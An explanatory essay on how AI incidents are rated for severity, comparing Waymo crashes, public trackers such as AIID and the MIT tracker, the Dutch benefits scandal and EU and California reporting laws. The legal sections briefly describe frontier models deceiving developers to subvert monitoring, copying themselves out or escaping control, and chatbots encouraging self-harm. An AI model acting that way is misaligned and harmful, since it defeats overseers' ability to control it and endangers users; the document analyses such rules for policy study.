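# Classifying the severity of AI incidents when every party has a stake in the rating

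## What does it mean to rate the severity of an AI incident?

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. Rating its severity means placing it on an ordered scale by how bad the harm was or, under some schemes, how bad it could have been. Companies, regulators, researchers and the people who maintain public databases all rate incidents. They can agree on nearly every fact and still rate the same incident differently, as a car crash in California illustrates.

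At about 8:30 a.m. on January 23, 2026, a driverless car operated by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, hit a nine-year-old girl in a school zone in Santa Monica. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, described the collision in its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The girl got out of a car in a queue of traffic and crossed quickly between that car and the large SUV ahead of it. The Waymo was coming the other way at 17 mph. The limit there was 25 mph, though a 15-mph zone had ended about 40 feet back. The Waymo braked but still hit her, near its front right headlight. She fell, walked to the kerb, reported minor injuries and did not need medical transport.

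Waymo's account, *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), supports a very low rating. The car slowed to under 6 mph before contact. According to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. Impact energy rises with the square of speed, so if the model is right, the car hit her with less than a fifth of the energy it would have had with an attentive human driving.

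The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, began with a different question, whether the car had shown "appropriate caution" near an elementary school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and double-parked cars around. It proposed to examine this in *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the notice that opened its investigation. A comparison with a human in the same situation, presumably at the same speed, won't reassure anyone who thinks a careful driver would already have been going slower. It is even a bit uncertain whether the girl was hurt. Police said first responders had evaluated her and reported no injuries, while Waymo later told NHTSA of minor ones, according to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026).

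If the girl had stopped one step sooner, the same drive would have been a near miss, meaning an event that would have caused harm if circumstances had differed slightly. A hazard is a condition or event that could plausibly lead to an incident but has not yet done so, such as a driving system's tendency to go too fast past schools. A taxonomy is a set of categories for sorting incidents, for example by type of harm or by cause. Unlike a severity scale, it need not rank them, so it can include "physical injury" and "privacy breach" without placing either above the other. A threshold is the line on a scale, or in a definition, above which some duty or action applies. A trigger is the rule that attaches a specific action, such as a report to a regulator, to a classification.

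### The OECD's ladder

*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, sets out draft definitions that much later work relies on. It ranks harms that have happened on three levels of severity, and uses a separate scale with fewer levels for harms that have not happened yet.

| Level | What it takes |
|---|---|
| AI incident | An AI system directly or indirectly leads to injury or harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of certain rights-protecting laws, or harm to property, communities or the environment |
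| Serious AI incident | A death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a serious violation of those rights or laws, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment |
| AI disaster | A serious incident that disrupts the life of a community or society, perhaps beyond what it can handle with its own resources |
| AI hazard | An event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an AI incident |
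| Serious AI hazard | An event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster |

The levels nest, so every disaster is also a serious incident and every serious incident is also an incident. Santa Monica counts as an incident because the definition sets no minimum for an injury, but almost nobody would call it a serious one. The definition gives less guidance in harder cases. A death makes an incident serious, but most of the other criteria simply repeat the word "serious". Perset and Aranda acknowledge this, calling the assessment "highly context-dependent" and leaving each jurisdiction free to define it. They also allow smaller incidents to add up to a serious one, without specifying how many it takes.

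Definitions also differ on near misses. Perset and Aranda class them as hazards. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count them as incidents and use "hazard" for a condition of the system before anything has happened. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compared the definitions in use and found that most policy definitions require harm to have occurred, while several broader ones include harm that might have occurred. Two annual counts of "AI incidents" may therefore cover different kinds of events.

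A single fixed definition is also hard to apply. The OECD runs a monitor that collects news stories and gives them AI-generated labels, which the OECD does not treat as its official view. One entry, *Waymo Robotaxi Deployment Raises Safety Concerns After Near-Miss in San Francisco* (2026), concerns a robotaxi that narrowly avoided a toddler in a crosswalk. It is labelled a "hazard" because no harm occurred. Another entry, *Waymo Robotaxis Cause Community Disruption and Safety Incidents in the US* (2025), covers a robotaxi that illegally passed a stopped school bus in Atlanta. Nobody was hurt, but it is labelled an "incident" because the safety risk itself was counted as harm to persons. Under the plain wording of the 2024 definitions, the school bus case looks like a hazard too. If either event qualifies as an incident, it is arguably the one with the toddler, since Perset and Aranda include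 psychological harm under health and the monitor's entry mentions distress.

### Four quantities in one number

Even if everyone agreed on the definitions, a single severity level would still combine at least four quantities: the harm done, the harm that was possible, the number of people affected, and the confidence that the AI system caused any of it. Perset and Aranda list eleven dimensions of harm in an annex, including scope, reversibility and recurrence. Causal confidence is not among them, and their definition of an incident includes harm that an AI system leads to only "indirectly".

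Harm done is usually the easiest to establish, despite the problems with police reports. Possible harm depends on which circumstance one imagines changing, and different fair comparisons give different answers. Waymo compared its car with a human driver in the same situation. NHTSA is asking whether the car should have approached the situation differently. Someone else might change when the girl came out. At 17 mph a car covers about 25 feet a second, so if she had come out half a second later, it could have had 12 fewer feet in which to brake.

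A second Waymo event, eleven days before the Santa Monica crash, shows the problem more clearly. In *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the NTSB describes a driverless car in Austin, Texas, that stopped for a school bus with its red lights on and its stop arms out. The car sent a remote assistance worker in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while students were boarding. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

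| Measure | Santa Monica, January 23 | Austin, January 12 | Which ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm done | One child with minor injuries | None | Santa Monica |
| Harm possible | Death of a child | Death of one or more children | Austin, or a tie |
| People affected | One child struck | Several students exposed, none struck | Austin, if exposure counts |
| Confidence that the AI caused it | Fairly high: software was driving, though the girl ran out | Lower: a human gave the wrong answer | Santa Monica |

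The entries on possible harm and causation are judgements, and the NTSB had not determined a probable cause for either event when it published its accounts in March 2026.

The ranking of the Santa Monica and Austin events depends on two probabilities that nobody has measured, so I use invented numbers to show how easily it can change. Suppose a minor injury scores 1 and a death scores 300. If a child who runs out as the girl did nearly always suffers a minor injury, but dies about once in 300 times, the Santa Monica event has an expected score of roughly 2. If driving past a school bus while children are boarding kills a child once in 100 passes, the Austin event scores 3 and ranks above Santa Monica. If it kills a child once in 1,000 passes, Austin scores 0.3 and ranks well below.

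The ranking also depends on what counts as one event. The Austin and Atlanta school districts had recorded 25 such passes between them, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The OECD's wording allows these to be treated as a single series, which scores 7.5 even at the lower death rate and puts the school bus case back at the top. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether to count a recurring failure as one incident or many.

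### What the rating is for

People rate incidents to keep a record, to compare one period with another, and to trigger action. An error that is harmless for one of these purposes can make the rating useless for another.

A record of an incident can be fairly vague and still be useful. The AI Incident Database, a public tracker open to submissions from anyone, lists the Santa Monica crash as *Incident 1361*. The entry is full of words like "reportedly" and "allegedly", and it has no severity level. An automated classifier has filed the crash under "lack of capability or robustness", a description Waymo would surely dispute. In a record, that is a minor problem, because editors can correct the entry later or list two rival classifications side by side. Omissions are much worse, because researchers can't learn from near misses that nobody files.

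Comparing severity over time requires consistent ratings more than accurate ones. If coders, the people or AI models who assign the ratings, always score events too high by the same amount *b*, the error cancels when an analyst subtracts one year's average from the next. If the error is *b*₁ in one year and *b*₂ in the next, the apparent change includes *b*₂ − *b*₁ on top of any real change in the events. Revising a form or definition can shift the error in this way, even when the revision is an improvement. NHTSA changed the data fields for its automated-vehicle crash reports in June 2025 and keeps the earlier files in a separate archive. Anyone who plots a trend across that date first has to work out how much of it comes from the change in reporting.

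When a rating triggers an action, only errors that cross the threshold matter. If the threshold lies between levels 3 and 4, rating a minor event 2 instead of 1 changes nothing, but rating an event 3 instead of 4 means that no action follows. The decision often has to be made early, when few facts are known. One remedy is a threshold that requires very little judgement. NHTSA requires companies to report a crash involving an automated driving system if, among other criteria, someone dies or goes to hospital, an air bag deploys, or a "vulnerable road user", a term that includes pedestrians, is struck. The girl in Santa Monica did not go to hospital and accounts of her injuries differed, but Waymo still had to report the crash because its car had struck a pedestrian. It filed the report on January 28, and NHTSA opened its investigation the same day.

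That threshold applies to reports from companies, but regulators can act without a company report. NHTSA opened its school-bus investigation in October 2025 based on a single media report from Atlanta, with no crashes or injuries on file. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update that December. In November 2026, Claims Journal reported, NHTSA began to review whether the update had worked, since most of the violations had come after it. A severity scale based only on harm done would have rated all of these events zero.

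Once a rating can trigger an investigation or a recall, people have a reason to care whether an event crosses the threshold. Wei and Heim note that some reporting systems exist for learning and others for holding companies to account, and that few manage both, because a company that fears a fine is less willing to volunteer what went wrong. Interested parties can argue for a higher or lower rating without saying anything false, by choosing whether to stress actual or possible harm. After a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, the company stressed the possible harm, arguing that a human driver would have hit her harder. On the school bus events in Austin, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, stressed the actual harm, saying that none had involved a collision, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). Both statements may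 well be true. A critic could make the opposite choice in each case, citing the child who was hit in Santa Monica and the children who might have been hit in Austin.

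## How do the public trackers classify incidents?

Outside a few closely regulated fields, such as driverless cars, most public classifications of AI incidents come from trackers, which are databases that collect and sort incident reports. Trackers rely mostly on news reports, so journalists determine much of what is available to be rated. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) worked with two trackers, the AI Incident Database (AIID) and the OECD's monitor, in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. They warn that such databases over-represent acute, dramatic events reported in English and under-represent slow, widespread harm.

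Some trackers only file the stories or sort them by type of harm. The MIT AI Incident Tracker scores each one for severity in 13 separate categories.

### One database, several taxonomies

Human editors run AIID. They group the reports about one event under a single incident number and record who allegedly built the system, who deployed it and whom it harmed. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives their working definition of an incident, which covers both alleged harm and near misses affecting people, property or the environment, as long as the event implicates an AI system. The editors classify evidence that a system could do harm later separately, as "issues", a category they plan to align with the OECD's hazards.

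The editors let outside groups apply their own taxonomies to the incidents rather than rating severity themselves. The reason, McGregor (2021) wrote in *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents*, is that reasonable parties will have good grounds for classifying the same incident differently. But one incident can carry labels from four schemes, and nobody is responsible for reconciling them, so a reader who wants to know how bad it was has to pick a scheme first.

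Entries also vary enormously in how many cases they cover. Mengesha and colleagues tried to count conversations in which American users went to a chatbot for support and it encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. For 2024, their software found two matching entries in AIID, each about one suicide. For 2025, it found 12 and estimated that they covered between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Nine of the 12 concerned individuals or safety tests, so nearly all of the estimated rise must come from the other three, which are composite entries. One of these draws on an OpenAI statement about its users.

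Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) built the first taxonomy that the AI Incident Database (AIID) hosted. The first edition, from 2021, included severity ratings, with one field for the overall level. Georgetown students applied that edition to about 100 incidents. The current edition has no severity ratings, but AIID's *CSETv0* page still has the first edition's definitions.

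| Level | Criterion in CSET's first edition |
|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor inconvenience or expense, easy to remedy |
| Minor | Limited damage to property, social stability, the political system or civil liberties, or a near miss of this |
| Moderate | Injuries but no deaths, or a material effect on financial, property, social or political interests or civil liberties, or a near miss of this |
| Severe | A small number of deaths or grave injuries, or significant disruption of those interests or liberties on at least a regional or national scale, or a near miss of this |
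| Critical | Many deaths, or serious disruption of financial, property, social or political interests on a national or global scale, or a near miss of this |

From "minor" upwards, a near miss counts as much as actual harm. The Santa Monica crash would be rated moderate because the girl had minor injuries, or severe if the coder thought she had almost died. The coders seem not to have worried much about the difference. They could not say whether 44 incidents involved harm or a near miss, yet they marked severity as unclear in only 16. At least 27 incidents therefore have a severity level even though the coders did not know whether anyone had been harmed.

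*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) sets out the framework for the second edition, which drops the overall level. It divides harm into tangible and intangible. Tangible harm, such as a broken arm, a wrecked car or lost income, is material, so an outsider can observe and verify it. Any amount counts, even scraped skin. Intangible harm, such as discrimination or a violation of civil rights, usually leaves nothing that an outsider can observe directly. The categories reflect how easily harm can be verified, not how bad it is, so denying a whole town its voting rights counts as intangible.

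For tangible harm, CSET's annotators separate harm that happened from near misses and from less immediate dangers. They don't attempt this for intangible harm, because the line is blurrier and news reports often lack the necessary detail. Hoffmann and Frase describe an AI-operated camera at a Scottish football match that kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would call this a disappointment for the fans, while others would say it harmed the fans or the referee by causing emotional distress.

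CSET also counts a harm as AI harm only if it would not have happened had the system been absent or behaved differently. Two annotators classify each incident independently and reviewers then check the result, according to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*. Many incidents in the database do not meet the definition. Of 13 in public administration, nine met it. By 2024 the second edition covered 214 of AIID's more than 750 incidents. Hoffmann and Frase left severity and spread to future versions because work on how to measure them, particularly for intangible harm, was still under way.

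The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy (GMF), which AIID also hosts, covers the causes of incidents. Annotators record what the system was for, what technology it used and which technical failures led to the harm. News reports rarely identify the technical failure, so each label is marked with a confidence level. According to the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page, "known" means that the label almost certainly applies, and "potential" means that it probably does. A label can be marked "known" without confirmation from the developer.

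*A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) describes the first trial of GMF, in which PhD-level researchers and engineers annotated 41 incidents. Of their labels, 51 per cent were only "potential". The annotators gave each incident an average of 1.2 goals but 3.8 failure causes, which suggests that they often had several candidate explanations, though a real incident can have several causes. Annotators attach the passage that supports each label and can add their reasoning, so a later annotator can upgrade or downgrade the label. GMF has no severity field. It also fits poorly when a system did what its user wanted, as with a deepfake, because there may be no technical failure to label.

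### AIAAIC and the OECD monitor

The AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository (AIAAIC) is a separate collection with a wider scope, which can include incidents involving simple automated rules as well as machine learning. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) pooled 342 AIAAIC entries with 6,297 software security advisories. It says the AIAAIC entries read like news summaries, and it treats its counts for the AIAAIC categories as less reliable than its other counts.

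AIAAIC's human annotators label types of harm but do not score the severity of each case. Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) wanted to use these labels to prioritize harms in *AI Harmonics*, so they worked with an ordering of severity and tested whether their results held under other orderings. They mention the MIT tracker as an example of a dataset that already has numerical ratings.

AIAAIC and AIID both show steep growth in incidents, but Hoffmann and Frase found that their totals differed substantially. They attribute the gap to different ideas of what AI harm is and different ways of collecting cases. Counts from the two trackers are therefore not interchangeable.

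The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, the source of the automated labels for the San Francisco and Atlanta robotaxi cases, gives a summary and a reason with each label, so readers can at least see the reasoning and disagree with it. In the OECD's *Dutch Probation Service Suspends Faulty AI Recidivism Algorithm* (2026), for example, the summary describes errors in formulas and data that made offenders look less likely to reoffend than they were, and the explanation for the label begins with the system's direct effect on decisions about individuals.

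The choice between incident and hazard is a very coarse severity rating. The definitions by Perset and Aranda include two higher levels, serious incident and disaster, but the explanation in each entry covers only whether harm has happened, so the label alone doesn't distinguish a minor injury from a plane crash.

### The MIT tracker

The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes incidents from AIID and adds severity ratings. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* puts the number of incidents at about 1,600. Arcola AI builds and runs the tracker's software, which uses a large language model to classify the incidents.

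*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes an early version of the software, which called Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, twice for each incident. On the first call, the model read the reports, wrote a summary, listed the harms by category and assigned labels for risk and cause. On the second, it rated the severity of each harm from that list alone, without the reports' commentary. It also wrote a short justification for each decision and judged whether the reports contained enough information for a reliable answer.

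Ten of the tracker's categories derive from CSET's taxonomy. Five are material: bodily harm, lost money, and damage to property, infrastructure or the environment. The other five are breaches of privacy, differential treatment, toxic or malicious content, violations of human or civil rights, and harm to democratic norms. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* lists three later additions: psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to people's ability to know what is true), and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

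Each category has five levels, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), with criteria that MIT describes as quantifiable. Such criteria work better for deaths and money than for civil rights, where the level depends more on how the reports are worded. The bottom level covers both trivial harm and no reported harm of that type, so a large number of "negligible" ratings is very weak evidence of how often AI causes small harms.

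A few published ratings show how the upper levels work in practice. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analysed a June 2026 export of the tracker containing 1,498 incidents. The model gave AIID's Incident 3, which concerns the Boeing 737 Max, a 4 for direct physical harm. The aircraft's two crashes killed 346 people, so hundreds of deaths, at least as the reports presented them, were rated one level below catastrophic. CSET's first edition also had five levels but required only "many" deaths for its top level, critical, so a coder using it would presumably have given the same incident a 5.

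For each harm category, the export contains separate ratings for direct harm, indirect harm, and harm that the model inferred from the description. The original ten categories therefore produce 30 ratings per incident. An analyst's results can depend on which type of rating they use. Giudici and colleagues calculated how far the ratings in each category lean towards the top of the scale. By that measure, financial loss ranked fourth of ten for direct harm and first for inferred harm, with the same incidents and the same model.

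The tracker has no overall severity level because, as Mylius wrote, "We do not assert equivalence between harm levels across categories". A 4 for privacy is worse than a 3 for privacy, but not necessarily as bad as a 4 for physical harm. People who want a single number have to invent a rule that has no basis in the scale, and different rules can rank the same incidents differently. Suppose incident A scores 4 in one category and 1 in the other 12, while incident B scores 3 in four categories and 1 in the other nine. A is worse by highest score, but B is worse by total score, 21 to 16.

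*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) presents a procedure for deciding which incidents need an international response and applies it to real cases. The procedure uses MIT's harm categories and a severity threshold at level 4. A wave of sexual deepfakes and the psychological harm from chatbots both scored 3 in several categories and reached 4 in none, although regulators had clearly treated them as severe. MIT's psychological category may partly solve this problem, but it does not help with adding up harms across categories.

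Near misses count for less on the MIT scale than under CSET's first edition, because the MIT scale rates the harm an incident caused. Gomez and colleagues rated a security hole in a platform for AI agents 2 to 3 for the harm it had done, though they thought it could have reached 4 or 5 if attackers had exploited it. The Austin school bus case would probably get a 1 for direct physical harm, regardless of the danger to the children.

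MIT also acknowledges that a scale for individual incidents misses diffuse harm that builds up over many events, such as labour displacement. Only 24 of the 1,498 incidents in the June export fall under socioeconomic and environmental harms, compared with 567 under malicious actors. The low count could understate the socioeconomic damage AI does, because a factory that gradually stops hiring may never produce a news story that an editor could file as an incident.

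| Scheme | Who assigns the label | Sources | Is severity rated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Human editors | News and other public reports, from submitters and editors | No |
| CSET, first edition | Georgetown students | AIID's reports | Yes, one overall level that includes near misses |
| CSET, second edition | Two human annotators, then reviewers | AIID's reports | No, only the type of harm and, if tangible, whether it happened |
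| GMF | Technical experts | AIID's reports, similar past incidents and expert knowledge | No, but each label has a confidence marker |
| AIAAIC | Human annotators | Mostly news | No, only the type of harm |
| OECD monitor | Automated classifier | News | Coarsely, as incident or hazard |
| MIT tracker | AI model | AIID's reports | Yes, five levels in each of 13 categories, with no overall level |

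### The Dutch benefits scandal under each scheme

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows how these differences affect a single case. Investigations found that from 2013 the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families of benefits fraud, according to a press story in the AI Incident Database's *Report 1404*. The authority predicted fraud with a model that treated a second nationality as a risk factor. Families lost their benefits and fell into debt, and many children went into foster care. The Dutch cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021.

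In the table, "published" means that the label appears in a public record or in the scheme's documentation. "Author's application" means that the author chose the label by applying the scheme's criteria, and the scheme's own coders could well choose another.

| Scheme | Classification | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AIID | Incident, dated 1 September 2018 | Published |
| CSET, first edition | Severe | Author's application |
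| CSET, second edition | Tangible harm (financial loss) and intangible harm (differential treatment by origin, citizenship or immigrant status) | Published |
| GMF | "Lack of transparency" (known), "distributional bias" (potential) | Author's application |
| AIAAIC | Financial harm and discrimination, with no level | Author's application |
| OECD monitor | Incident | Author's application |
| OECD definitions of 2024 | Serious incident | Author's application |
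| MIT tracker, type of risk | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation, plus loss of human agency and autonomy, and lack of capability or robustness | Published, by an AI model |
| MIT tracker, severity | Above negligible for financial loss, differential treatment, rights and psychological harm, with no overall level | Author's application |

The two overall ratings, severe and serious, are both close calls. CSET's first edition rates a case critical if it "seriously" disrupted political interests on a national scale, and severe if it "significantly" disrupted them. The fall of a government could count as either. The damage to civil liberties doesn't help choose between the two ratings, because CSET's definition of "critical" doesn't mention civil liberties. Under the OECD's definitions, a coder could argue that the scandal was a disaster because it disrupted the life of a community, if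 the affected families count as one. But "serious incident" seems the better fit, because the country as a whole carried on.

CSET's published note on *Incident 101* in the AI Incident Database mentions financial harm and then intangible harm. The MIT label puts discrimination first and doesn't mention money. The two classifications don't really conflict, because MIT's labels for type of risk have no category for financial loss. Mylius added the severity scale partly to supply one, but someone who looked only at the risk label would still miss the debts.

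The trackers also differ on what counts as AI. CSET's second edition covers machine learning and similar techniques and excludes rule-based and statistical formulas. Hoffmann and Frase give the example of a kidney-function formula that underestimated the risk to Black patients. It probably affected tens of thousands of people, but the scheme excludes it because it is only an equation. The Dutch model is included, apparently because reports described it as a "self-learning black box". If the tax authority had used a fixed points system with the same penalty for a second nationality, the families would have been no better off, but CSET would exclude the case, while AIAAIC could keep it.

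Causation is harder still to classify, because people and policies caused so much of the damage. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) lists harsh rules, rigid readings of the law, ruthless recovery of benefits and obstruction of investigations. A missing signature could be enough for an accusation. AIID requires only that an AI system be implicated, and the OECD's definition accepts an indirect role, so the case qualifies easily under both. CSET's test is whether the harm would have happened without the model's behaviour. Some of the 26,000 families may well have been harmed anyway, but none of the schemes has a field for how many. GMF's failure causes are technical, so they would capture the model's bias but leave out the decision to pursue families ruthlessly for repayment.

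The case is also hard to delimit. AIID gives it a single date in 2018, although the accusations went back to 2013. Paeth and colleagues use it as an example of an incident with no clear start or end, and describe the difficulty of choosing between one entry for the whole scandal and one for each family. The harm to a family that lost its benefits and went into debt would probably be rated "moderate" on CSET's first scale, so separate entries would turn one severe incident into thousands of moderate ones.

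Two of the six reports under Incident 101 concern a different system. They are *Wired* articles about a welfare algorithm in Rotterdam, which the consulting firm Accenture first developed and the city later took over. In the procedure Mylius described, the model processes every report attached to an incident, so its input on the national scandal may include facts about a different algorithm run by a different authority. The AI Incident Database marks the MIT labels for the case as machine-made and not corrected by a person.

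## Which classifications trigger legal duties?

A few laws define categories of AI incident that can lead to mandatory reports or fines. The main ones are the EU's "serious incident" and the "critical safety incident", a term that California introduced and New York and Illinois adopted. Both are yes-or-no categories rather than severity scales, and the company that made the system is usually the first to decide whether an event qualifies. By contrast, if the MIT tracker's model gives an incident a 3 that should have been a 4, nobody has to file a report or pay a fine.

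### The EU's "serious incident"

Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence, defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" at least one of four outcomes:

- (a) a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- (b) a disruption to the running of critical infrastructure that is both serious and irreversible
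- (c) an infringement of obligations under EU law that are intended to protect fundamental rights
- (d) serious harm to property or the environment

This is close to the OECD's 2024 definition, but clause (c) is looser because it requires only an infringement of rights, while Perset and Aranda require a serious violation. Under a literal reading, a hiring system that illegally rejects one applicant because of her ethnicity has caused a serious incident, but a warehouse robot that breaks a worker's finger may not have. The Dutch benefits scandal was borderline on the trackers' severity scales, but it would be easy to classify here because the discrimination alone would probably satisfy clause (c).

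The other three clauses depend on the word "serious", which the Act leaves undefined. "Irreversible" is also open to dispute. If an AI system causes a two-day blackout, a company could argue that the disruption was reversible because the power came back. "Indirectly" widens the definition and can bring in many events, such as a doctor harming a patient after relying on a system's wrong reading of a scan. Near misses don't count, because the system has to have led to one of the four outcomes.

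Article 73 attaches the duty. The provider of a high-risk AI system, meaning roughly the company that developed it or sells it under its own name, must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. It must do so immediately once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. There are also outer limits, which run from the day the provider (or in some cases the organisation using the system) becomes aware of the incident:

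- 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a "widespread infringement", which affects people in several member states
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for everything else

The first report can be incomplete. The provider must then investigate. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not change the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Organisations that use the system, such as hospitals or employers, must tell the provider if they spot a serious incident.

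If a provider fails to report an incident because it wrongly decided the incident wasn't serious, the member state sets the penalty. The Act lists the duties whose breach can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, and the reporting duty in Article 73 is not on the list. A company that gives an authority misleading answers to a request for information faces a separate fine of up to €7.5 million or 1 per cent of turnover.

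Article 73 has the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026, but it probably applies to almost no one yet. It covers only high-risk systems, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone the high-risk rules, including those that determine which systems are high-risk. The rules would start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A provider therefore has good grounds to treat the reporting duty as not yet in effect until the date that covers its system. Driverless cars fall under EU vehicle law and are exempt from most of the AI Act, so the Santa Monica crash would not have triggered Article 73 even if it had happened in Europe.

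The Commission published draft guidance on serious incidents on 26 September 2025, nearly two months after the Act's deadline, and took comments until 7 November. It is safest to treat that text as still a draft. Even a final version would not bind a court, though a company that followed it could cite the Commission's own reading of "serious".

### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

A different EU duty has applied since 2 August 2025. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations belongs to this class. Providers of these models must track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, "without undue delay". In August 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine providers that breach this duty.

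"Without undue delay" is vague, so the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, replaces it with numbers. A company that signs the safety chapter of the Code commits to sending a first report within these limits, counted from when it learns that its model was involved:

| Outcome | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
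| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, infringement of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days |

Signatories also promise updates at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

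The Code adds the second row. Article 3(49) does not mention cybersecurity breaches, so under the statute alone, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training, which are all a thief needs to run it) counts only once it leads to one of the four outcomes. Under the Code, the theft itself counts if it is "serious".

Here too the developer makes the first judgement, and it has less information than the maker of a single product. Thousands of other companies' applications may run on a general-purpose model, and its developer may first learn of a death from a newspaper. If a man kills himself after months of conversation with a chatbot, the developer has to decide whether the model "indirectly" led to his death. The Code requires only a reasonable likelihood, but two honest people could easily disagree about what is reasonably likely.

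The Code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it. A company that hasn't signed is still bound by Article 55, but not by the Code's numbers. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if the breach was intentional or negligent. A provider that misjudged a case therefore has a defence if it took reasonable care, but not if it never assessed the case.

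### California's "critical safety incident"

California's law applies to "frontier developers", companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which is ten times the EU's figure. Secondary accounts disagree about what harm it requires, so the wording matters. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

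1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, modifies them or takes them, and this "results in death or bodily injury".
2. Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
3. Someone dies or is physically injured because of "loss of control" of a frontier model.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

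The second and fourth clauses depend on the definition of a catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as damage. The model must also have done one of three things in that incident: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evaded the control of its developer or user.

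The first clause is narrow. If a foreign intelligence service stole the full weights of the world's most capable model and nobody was hurt, the theft would not be a critical safety incident under that clause, but a signatory of the EU Code would have five days to report it.

A second definition in the same statute probably causes part of the confusion in secondary accounts. SB 53 also adds whistleblower protections to California's Labor Code, where the first clause of the definition includes "damage to, or loss of, property" as well as death and injury, and extends to foundation models below the frontier threshold. The Labor Code version helps determine only which employees the protections cover, namely those responsible for managing the risk of such incidents, and does not widen what a developer must report. Someone who quotes it as the reporting trigger will wrongly conclude that a costly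 theft of weights is reportable.

The second clause is ambiguous. Suppose a model gives expert help with a nerve agent to a terrorist, whose attack kills 12 people. The developer can argue that no catastrophic risk materialised, because a catastrophic risk means more than 50 casualties. A regulator can reply that there was a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50, that the attack was that risk materialising, and that the 12 deaths are harm resulting from it. I think the regulator's reading fits the law's purpose better, but the text doesn't settle it. None of the other three clauses would cover the attack, since nobody stole the weights, the model did what its user asked, and it did not deceive its developer.

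Under the third clause a single injury is enough, so whether an incident qualifies depends on the meaning of "loss of control", which the statute does not define. A model that copies itself to an outside server and then disrupts a hospital would presumably qualify if a patient came to harm. A chatbot that encourages a user to kill himself is much harder to classify. Its developer did not intend this and its safeguards failed, but most engineers would call that a malfunction and reserve "loss of control" for a model that escapes human direction. The same suicide could therefore be reportable within 10 days in the EU but not reportable in California.

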